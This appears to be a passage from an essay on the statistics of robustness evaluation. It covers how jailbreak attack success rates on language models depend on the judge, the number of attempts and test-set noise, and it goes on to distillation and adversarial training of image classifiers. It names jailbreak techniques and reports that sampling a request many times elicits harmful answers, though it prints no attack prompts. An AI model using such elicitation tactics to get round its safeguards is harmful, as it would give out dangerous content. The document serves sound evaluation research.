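The usual robustness score for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets the model to answer. Researchers call such attacks jailbreaks. Scoring a classifier only requires comparing its predicted label with the correct one, but scoring a language model requires a judge to decide whether each response really answers the request. The judge can be a person or a list of refusal phrases, but is often another language model.

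The test sets are small. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses three common ones: AdvBench (520 requests), SORRY-Bench (440) and the test portion of HarmBench (320).

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable if they estimate probabilities that are meaningful to compare, and if both estimates are accurate. To define the probability, a study must state:

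- which responses count as a success
- which population of harmful requests the test set represents
- what the attacker knows and can do
- how the results of several attempts combine into one result per request.

Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison fair. They found a similar mismatch in a 2023 paper, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The 2023 researchers generated one final response per request for the older attack, but 392 for their own, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest.

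The requests themselves may also be unsuitable. Models answered between 31% and 52% of another study's 160 "harmful" requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly violate it for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

Harmless requests in a test set can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose 10% of the requests are harmless, and the baseline model answers all of those while the defended model refuses half. If the judge counts every answer as a successful attack, the defended model's attack success rate will be five percentage points lower than the baseline's even if both models handle the harmful requests the same way.

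### One success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Many studies count a request as a success if any attempt works. This rule can greatly change the gap between two models:

| Attempts per request | Model with 1% per attempt | Model with 2% per attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
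| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 9 points |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 24 points |
| 392 | 98% | almost 100% | 2 points |

Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks revise each attempt based on the last and some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose two models both have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. On the first model, every request has a 1% chance per attempt, so at least one of 50 attempts succeeds for 39% of requests. On the second, 2% of requests have a 50% chance per attempt and the rest have none, so at least one of 50 attempts succeeds for only 2% of requests.

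If 20% of single attempts succeed, the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts can be anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%, depending on how the chances of success are spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread on two Llama 2 chat models. They sent 100 requests to each model 49 times under each of 49 settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

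In another test, a Llama 2 model received each of 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The requests came from an earlier study, whose best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model, with a margin of four points, though that study used a different judge. An evaluator who allows an attack 50 attempts should therefore also send the unaltered request 50 times.

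### How judge error changes a gap

A judge's true positive rate is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes. For single attempts, the rate we expect to observe is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true positive rate}\times a + \text{false positive rate}\times(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the true attack success rate. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of successes on each. Its false positive rate is 5% on the first model and 10% on the second:

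- First model: 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%
- Second model: 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 26%

The two models are equally safe, but the second appears less safe by four points. A study with about 1,800 requests per model would have an 80% chance of finding this false difference statistically significant, and a larger test would make it look even more certain.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still produce different attack success rates for them when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Its true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on one model and 90% and 30% on the other, so the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.

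The choice of judge can also change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of one jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rates were 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge based on ChatGPT.

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With rates of 90% and 5%, a true gap of ten points would appear as 8.5. The judge's errors therefore shrink the gap, but they don't reverse the models' order unless the judge is worse than guessing.

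An evaluator who knows the error rates can recover the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

For the two models above, this gives 0.17/0.85 and 0.16/0.80, which both equal 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into its estimate in a similar way and allows them to differ between groups of responses.

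The judge's error rates are hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose people check 100 failed attempts from each model and find that the judge got five wrong on one model and ten on the other. The uncertainty in these two false positive rates alone gives the corrected difference a 95% interval of about ±7 points. A few hundred hand-checked responses can therefore show that a judge is badly biased, but they can't confirm a gain of two or three points.

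False positives matter most for well-defended models. If the true attack success rate is only 1%, a judge that detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes would report a rate of 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes would be false. A fall from 5.9% to 5.0% could mean that the defence stopped every attack, or that it changed the wording of refusals and the judge mistook fewer of them for successes.

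There is evidence that judges can work well on related tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges under several designs. When the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, the mean absolute deviation from human ratings was 0.11 points. They consider most judges reliable in aggregate, although design choices can still affect the results. Their tasks did not include responses to jailbreaks, which may be harder to judge. Even on their tasks, the deviation is about 2% of the scale's range, which is small for most purposes but similar to many gains that robustness papers report.

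### Eight attacks and three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge and the number of attempts affect published rates. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. They used three judges. The first, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

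The averages over the three models show how much depends on the judge:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack that used low-resource languages ranked first with two judges and last with the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal. The classifier gave the first attack a much higher success rate than the Qwen3 judge did, and the other two much lower rates, so neither judge was consistently stricter. We can't calculate any judge's error rates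 without independent labels for each response.

The Qwen3 judge was not fully independent either. The same model helped write or select prompts for two of the eight attacks, which may have favoured them. One of the two, the persuasive prompts, had the highest average success rate under that judge.

Changing the number of attempts also changed how the attacks ranked. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and an attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both attacks were allowed up to five, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The researchers had also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of its fall.

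If every request had the same 32% chance of success and the attempts were independent, DeepInception would have succeeded on 85% of requests within five attempts. The observed 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others, although with 50 requests part of the shortfall could be chance.

The gaps of 32 and 50 points between the two attacks are too large for the choice of 50 requests to explain, but that choice could explain smaller gaps in the same study. With the Qwen3 judge, DeepInception's 32% on Vicuna was two points below the 34% of two other attacks, a difference of one request out of 50. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim that any difference is statistically significant.

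#### A hundred attempts without a jailbreak

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times. With one attempt per request, none had been a success according to any of the three judges, but zero successes in 50 requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. With 100 attempts, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge.

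Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if none succeeded. With a perfect judge, a model with a true success rate of 1% per attempt would get the same score. A false positive rate of about 0.7% per response would be enough to produce the 50% result without any real successes.

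The researchers' own reading of the responses suggests that most of those successes were real. They estimated that the model had answered about 42% of the requests at least once, and they largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the responses it had counted as successes. They describe this estimate as informal and subjective, but it is the study's best evidence that repeated attempts exposed unsafe behaviour and not only errors by the judge.

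*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes collecting several responses that the judge accepts for each request, instead of stopping at the first, so that one false positive is less likely to decide the result. The paper also multiplies each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after this correction. In the earlier example with observed rates of 22% and 26%, precision is 82% and 69%, and the correction gives 18% for both models. This removes the false gap but leaves the rate two points too low, because the correction doesn't add back the successes the judge missed.

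### Noise from requests, answers and judges

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is uncertain because the evaluator tests only some of the possible requests and sees only some of the possible answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. They correspond to the parts of Miller's variance formula for differences between requests and for repeated runs on the same request. Data noise is large when some requests succeed much more often than others, and prediction noise is large when the same request sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

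For a success rate of 20%, the total variance is always 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but its split between requests and answers can differ. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, all of the variance comes from the requests, and asking again adds no information. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, all of the variance comes from the answers. In that case, with 320 requests, averaging ten answers to each would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.7. The evaluator must average the ten results, because counting a request as a success if any of the ten succeeds would measure something else.

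Wang measured both kinds of noise on more than 100,000 pairs of language models, comparing the two models in each pair on the same questions. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result when the evaluator uses separate samples and one answer per question. Pairing the questions lowers this to about 8 points. Also averaging over many answers, which reduces prediction noise, lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

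All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct. Results on harmful requests may differ, because a model that refuses some requests every time has no prediction noise on them. Averaging would then help less than it does on HumanEval. An evaluator can check this by sending a few dozen requests repeatedly before the main test.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for tests with one answer per question: the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For attack success rates near 20%, and assuming that the rule carries over, this gives the following 95% margins:

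| Requests | Difference between separate samples | Paired difference, by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±16 points | ±11 points |
| 320 (HarmBench test portion) | ±6.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 440 (SORRY-Bench) | ±5.3 points | ±3.7 points |
| 520 (AdvBench) | ±4.9 points | ±3.4 points |

The margins of error for AdvBench are probably too small, because many of its requests are near-duplicates and the standard errors should be clustered to account for this. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates, but three of the 50 are still about how to break into government databases.

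#### The judge as a source of noise

These margins don't include variation from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under several wordings of the judge's instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions by itself added less than 0.5%.

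In this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included such choices. According to Messing's projection, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error on the safety test, at nine times the cost.

A larger test set does not solve this problem. Messing simulated evaluations using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. He wanted to estimate the average verdict over three judges and five wordings. With one judge and one wording, 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. The larger sample narrowed the intervals but left them centred on one judge's verdict.

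Messing's corrected errors may be too large for a comparison between two models. If one judge is stricter than another to the same degree with both models, much of that strictness cancels out when we subtract one model's rate from the other's. The judge's tendency to treat the two models' answers differently does not cancel out, as in the example with 22% and 26%. Messing's analysis does not include this interaction, so we can't use his figures to determine the error in a difference. Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right either, because they may share the same bias. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work.

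### Base, adversarially trained and distilled language models

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) compares the same kinds of model as the device study. Its base models include Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already refuses most plainly worded harmful requests. The adversarially trained version is trained to refuse attacked requests, using an existing method. The distilled version (the student) learns from a frozen copy of the base model (the teacher). The teacher is given the original request, and the student is given the attacked version. As the student generates its answer, training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's.

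Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that self-distillation led to lower attack success than adversarial training on two base models, but that the distilled models still refused too many harmless requests. To test whether a model will still refuse when its answer begins with compliant text, they took the openings from 59 of the base model's compliant answers and sampled eight continuations of each. The distilled model refused or deflected more often than the adversarially trained one at every opening length they tried.

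The 472 responses per model at each length are not independent samples, because they consist of eight continuations of each of 59 answers. If the rates are near 50% and we treat the two models' results as separate samples, the 95% margin for the difference is ±6 points if all continuations are independent and ±18 points if the eight continuations of an answer always have the same outcome. Pairing the two models' results by answer would narrow the margin. The consistent lead across lengths is weaker confirmation than it seems, because every length uses the same 59 answers.

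Judge error could also favour the distilled model. It trains only on attacked responses that a judge scores above 0.5 for harmfulness, so harmful answers that the judge misses go uncorrected. Suppose the true success rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the judge's true positive rate falls from 90% to 50% because most of the remaining harmful answers are the kind it misses. With a false positive rate of 5%, the observed success rate falls from 22% to 9.5%, a drop of 12.5 points when the true drop is 10. If the final test uses the same judge as training, a second judge or a hand-checked sample from each model would show whether this happened.

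A judge's error rate can also depend on the style of the answers. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) uses one judge, Llama Guard, to compare a base model with versions trained on short refusals, on a teacher's reasoning or on knowledge extracted from successful attacks. Most of the competing methods get the same 1,000 training examples, which makes the comparison fairer, but Llama Guard could still misjudge one-line refusals and long explanations at different rates.

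Distillation has mixed effects on a language model's safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller models inherited robustness from their teachers, and other work in which distillation weakened safety. In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), the average attack success rate over five sets of harmful requests was 47.4% for the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 5.9% for Llama3-8B, a related model that may not be its exact starting point. This gap is much larger than the margins of sampling error for such test sets.

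*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) compares a distilled medical model with its teacher and the base model on 5,000 harmful prompts. It does not include an adversarially trained model. The distilled model gave harmful answers to 65.28% of the prompts, the teacher to 48.88% and the base model to 47.66%. The gap between the distilled model and the teacher is large (16.40 percentage points), and the gap between the teacher and the base model is small (1.22 points).

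The distilled model's rate is 17.6 points above the base model's, and $z$ is about 18 even if we treat the results as separate samples. Judge error is also unlikely to explain the gap. If both models had a true rate of 45% and the judge caught successes equally often on each, its false positive rate would have to be 32 points higher on the distilled model to produce the whole gap. The teacher's rate is only 1.2 points above the base model's, with a $z$ of 1.2. That difference might be significant in a paired test, but under the same assumptions, a false positive rate 2.2 points higher on the teacher would produce it.

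## Whether a real gain of a few percent matters

A gain can pass every statistical test and still make no difference to the people who rely on the model. From here on, we assume the gain is real and consider how much it matters.

### Relative and absolute gains

The same change can look large or small depending on how a study expresses it. If robust accuracy rises five percentage points, from 90% to 95%, the relative increase is 5.6%, but the attack success rate halves from 10% to 5%. The attack success rate also halves when it falls from 2% to 1%, a change of only one point.

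In the device study, the 10% rise in targeted CLEVER amounts to 0.0021 in distance. If the minimal perturbation rises by the same amount, which a higher lower bound doesn't guarantee, an attacker who changes all 2,150 numbers in an input equally must shift each by another 0.000045. The study's FGSM attack shifts each number by 0.05, about 1,100 times as much.

The 5% rise in empirical robustness means the average successful FGSM attack changes an input by 6.48% of its size instead of 6.16%. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues gave PGD a budget 12 times as large as FGSM's, so an attacker like theirs could easily make a 5% larger change.

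### Which attackers a gain stops

Suppose a defence raises one sample's minimal perturbation from 0.50 to 0.55. The defence stops only attackers whose budget is at least 0.50 but below 0.55. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 would have failed anyway, and one with a budget of 0.6 still succeeds.

A robustness curve shows how many samples this saves. Let $S(b)$ be the share of samples that withstand a budget of $b$. If a defence multiplies every minimal perturbation by $k$, the share it saves at that budget is

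$$S(b/k) - S(b)$$

We can apply this to Paiton and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 models, drawing straight lines between the points on their curves. A 10% increase in every minimal perturbation ($k = 1.1$) would raise robust accuracy by these amounts:

| Budget ($\ell_2$) | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 1 | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |

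The same relative gain therefore saves from none to 53 of every 1,000 images. It saves the most where the curve is steep, because many images there have a minimal perturbation close to the attacker's budget. On the normally trained model, a budget of 1 is so far above the minimal perturbations that increasing them by 10% saves no images.

### How large gains usually are

Adversarial training makes a model much more robust than no defence does. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the normally trained model has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The 2018 adversarially trained model has 44.04%, though its clean accuracy is 7.64 points lower.

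Later progress came in smaller steps. The table orders the list's entries by publication date and shows each new leader, using the best known evaluation of each model. It leaves out a MeanSparse model that builds on the current leader.

| Date | Leader's robust accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 44.04 points over no defence |
| June 2019 | 54.92% | 10.88 points |
| December 2019 | 59.53% | 4.61 points |
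| October 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 points |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 points |
| July 2023 | 70.69% | 4.13 points |
| November 2023 | 71.07% | 0.38 points |
| July 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 points |

These steps don't come from better training methods alone. The last three leaders, for example, trained on 50 million to 300 million synthetic images.

We should expect smaller gains from research on distilling robust models, because it starts from a model that is already robust and usually keeps the network and the data fixed. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation efficiently passes it on to the student.

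Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a distillation method called CGARD in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*. For each training image, CGARD searches for one altered version that makes the student disagree with the teacher and another on which the teacher is at least as confident in the correct class as on the original. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs on both. For a small network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% with normal training, 48.04% with adversarial training, 52.02% with the best earlier distillation method in the comparison and 52.46% with CGARD. Across two networks and two datasets, CGARD beat the best earlier method by 0.44 to 0.72 points. Each dataset has 10,000 test images, so the smallest lead is 44 images. Li and colleagues don't report the number of training runs or any measure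 of spread.

*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a second method, which uses the trained student to refine its teacher and then trains the student further with the refined teacher. In 12 reported comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one such cycle gains 0.03 to 0.85 points over the method it extends, with a median just below 0.4. The results tables for these comparisons list one value per model without a spread. A third dataset has only 500 evaluation images, so one percentage point there is five images.

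Gains this small also depend on which competitors a paper includes. The CGARD paper leaves out another earlier method, AdaAD+IGDM, for which the CARD paper reports results with the same teacher and students. If we include it, CGARD trails by 0.19 points in the first of the four comparisons and leads by 0.52, 0.32 and 0.22 points in the others. Someone who simply wants a robust small network has other options too. RobustBench lists a network of the same type from 2022, trained without extra data, with a robust accuracy of 52.48% and a clean accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 52.46% and 82.96% for CGARD.

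The choice of teacher can matter far more than the choice of distillation method. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used the same method to train the same kind of student with four teachers. The students' robust accuracies ranged from 41.08% to 52.21%, a spread of 11 points. The least robust teacher (56.94%) produced the best student, while the most robust teacher (73.71%) produced a student with 44.07%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also classes the 56.94% model as a good teacher and the 73.71% model as a bad one.

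### The argument over marginal gains

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues argue that even marginal gains can be crucial in stopping attacks. However, Mandal and Guo (2023), in *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, count marginal improvements among the shortcomings of earlier defences. Either view can be right, depending on how people use the model.

A small gain in robustness matters most near a decision threshold. Suppose a system accepts a device when the network recognises at least half of 10,000 independent inputs. Lowering an attack's success rate from 51% to 49% of inputs would cut the rogue device's chance of being accepted from about 98% to about 2%. Away from the threshold, even a larger gain may make no difference. In the device study, distillation alone lowered the momentum method's success rate from 85% to 80%, which would still let the rogue device in under this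 rule.

Small gains can also help if attackers can't increase their budget, for example because a separate detector rejects inputs that differ too much from normal ones. The device study assumes no such limit, so an attacker who needs a 5% larger change can make one.

Another argument is that small gains add up. Fifteen successive increases of 5% would double the minimal perturbation if each new defence still works on top of the others. The evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues ran a second CARD cycle in three of their settings. The first cycle had added 0.36, 0.20 and 0.39 points to robust accuracy, and the second changed it by −0.04, 0.12 and 0.00. On RobustBench, the two steps smaller than one point account for only 1.07 of the 29.67 points gained since 2018. Small improvements may have contributed to the larger steps, but we can't tell from the list.

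A small gain matters even less when an attacker can choose among several inputs. If the images are independent, at least one of three random images is vulnerable 85.9% of the time at a robust accuracy of 52.02%, and 85.6% of the time at CGARD's 52.46%. With ten images, both figures are above 99.8%.

How much a loss of clean accuracy matters also varies. In the device study, both adversarially trained models lost about two percentage points of clean accuracy, but their lowest accuracy for any device was still about 80%. That is far above the 50% threshold, so the system would still accept every legitimate device. The margin may be smaller in practice, because the undefended architecture's lowest accuracy fell to 64% when the researchers tested it at temperatures outside its training range.

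In other applications, every additional mistake on a clean input has a cost. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that attackers alter, $G$ the gain in robust accuracy and $C$ the loss in clean accuracy. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $w$ times as much as a mistake on a clean one, the defence is worth having when

$$q\,w\,G > (1-q)\,C$$

If a mistake under attack is as harmful as a mistake on a clean input ($w = 1$), the 2018 adversarially trained model is worth its loss of clean accuracy when attackers alter more than 15% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, CGARD gains 0.44 points of robust accuracy over the best earlier method on one network but loses 1.32 points of clean accuracy, so it is the better choice only if attackers alter more than 75% of inputs. On the other network, it gains 0.58 points and loses 0.92, which lowers the threshold to 61%. If a mistake under attack is 100 times as harmful,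 the 75% threshold falls to about 3%. On CIFAR-100, CGARD's clean accuracy is no lower than that of the best earlier method, so even a small gain would be worth having if training takes about the same amount of compute.

A loss of accuracy can also be acceptable when it brings a different kind of protection. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a CIFAR-10 student scores 9.46 points lower than its teacher on clean accuracy and 4.02 points lower on robust accuracy. But an evaluator can prove robustness for 65.08% of images with the student and for almost none with the teacher.

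Small gains are worth pursuing when they have no downsides or when attackers are close to a limit they can't exceed. The device study doesn't show that either condition applies to its gains in CLEVER score and empirical robustness.

### The smallest gain worth having

An evaluator should decide how large a gain has to be before seeing the results, because almost any gain can seem worthwhile afterwards. One way is to solve the cost formula for $G$:

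$$G_{\min} = \frac{(1-q)\,C}{q\,w}$$

Suppose attackers alter 10% of inputs, a mistake on an altered input does five times as much harm as one on a clean input, and a defence lowers clean accuracy by two points. To make up for that loss, the defence must raise accuracy under attack by at least 0.9 × 2 / (0.1 × 5), or 3.6 points. If it lowers clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, a gain of 0.9 points is enough.

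The values in this formula are often guesses, so the evaluator should publish them and try a range of alternatives. When there is a threshold, it can replace the formula. A device check, for example, could require that the best available attack succeed on no more than 40% of inputs, which leaves some margin below 50%. Scores such as CLEVER are harder to use this way, because nobody can tell whether an extra 0.0021 matters without knowing how it changes attack success.

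### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally robust. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same 512 images. The models disagree on 15% of the images, and one leads by 0.5 points. The lead is not significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3 points, so the data are consistent with a gain of three points, which might well be worth having.

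An equivalence test can rule out all differences that are large enough to matter. The evaluator chooses a bound $\Delta$ in advance, usually the smallest difference worth having, and calculates the 90% interval:

$$d \pm 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

Here $d$ is the measured difference and SE is its standard error. If the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the models are equivalent for practical purposes. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gain of $\Delta$ or more and one to rule out a loss that large. Someone deciding whether a defence is worth adopting needs only the test for a gain of $\Delta$ or more.

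Showing that two models are equivalent can take more images than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. If equivalence means a difference of less than one percentage point, and two equally robust models disagree on 15% of images, a study needs about 12,800 images for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent.

#### A model compared with itself

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used an equivalence test to check whether optimizing how a language model runs makes its answers worse. Another language model rated the answers to 220 prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. Before the main run, Kaplan set 0.3 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Storing one model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16 changed its average rating by 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12, so the two versions were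 equivalent by that standard. With 3 bits, the rating fell by 0.70, with an interval from −0.85 to −0.55, so the whole interval was beyond the 0.3-point threshold.

Kaplan also included a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. The unmodified model answered every prompt twice, and the average ratings of the two sets differed by −0.05, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A clear difference would have pointed to a fault in the ratings or the analysis. On the 40 hardest problems alone, the difference was −0.33, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.07. That difference was not significant, but 40 problems were too few to establish equivalence, even though both sets of answers came from the same model.

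A null test can't show that a measurement would detect a real change, so Kaplan also included two versions with losses known from earlier work. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, though they came out larger than predicted.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a follow-up study, measured whether further training on harmful advice makes models behave less safely. The null test covered 40 model configurations on questions about self-interest, and two of the intervals excluded zero, the 5% expected by chance. The study uses ±5 percentage points as a reference for a negligible change, but Kaplan acknowledges that he did not fix this bound before taking the measurements.

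A finding that two models are equivalent may hold only under the conditions tested. In the follow-up study, a model trained on 75% harmful advice stayed within ±3 points of a model trained only on correct advice when both reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its rate of safe answers was 30 points lower. Two image classifiers could likewise be equivalent under one attack or budget and very different under another.

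For adversarial robustness, evaluators could run a null test by training the baseline twice with different seeds and attacking both networks. The CGARD and CARD papers happen to allow a similar comparison. Both report the group's own results for TRADES, a form of adversarial training, on the same type of network and dataset. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 47.63% in one paper and 49.18% in the other. The 1.55-point gap is more than twice CGARD's largest lead. The training settings may have differed, so this is not a clean null test, but it shows how far apart two results for the same method can be.

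### Four possible results

Suppose an evaluator has decided that the smallest gain worth having is one percentage point. The table shows four results that lead to different conclusions. The second is invented, and the others use published differences on 10,000 images. For the first, we treat the results as separate samples, and for the last three, we assume that the models disagree on 15% of images.

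| Comparison | Gain | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGARD against plain adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 4.42 | 3.0 to 5.8 | 3.3 to 5.6 | worthwhile gain |
| Two invented models on 100,000 images | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.64 | 0.20 to 0.60 | real but negligible gain |
| CARD's smallest gain, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −0.73 to 0.79 | −0.61 to 0.67 | practical equivalence |
| CGARD's largest lead over earlier distillation, CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | −0.04 to 1.48 | 0.08 to 1.36 | undecided |

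The first gain is worthwhile because even the lower end of its interval is above one point. The second gain is real because its interval excludes zero, but the interval also excludes any gain of one point or more. This result also passes the equivalence test, so a difference can be both statistically significant and practically equivalent to zero.

The third comparison shows that neither model leads by a full point, and this would hold even if the two models disagreed on a third of the images. It can't show which model is better. The fourth interval includes both zero and gains above one point, so the evaluator needs more data before accepting or dismissing the gain.

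These conclusions apply to particular trained networks. If we compared training methods instead, with one run each and a standard deviation of half a point between runs, the first gain would still be worthwhile, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 6.4 points. The other three results would become undecided.
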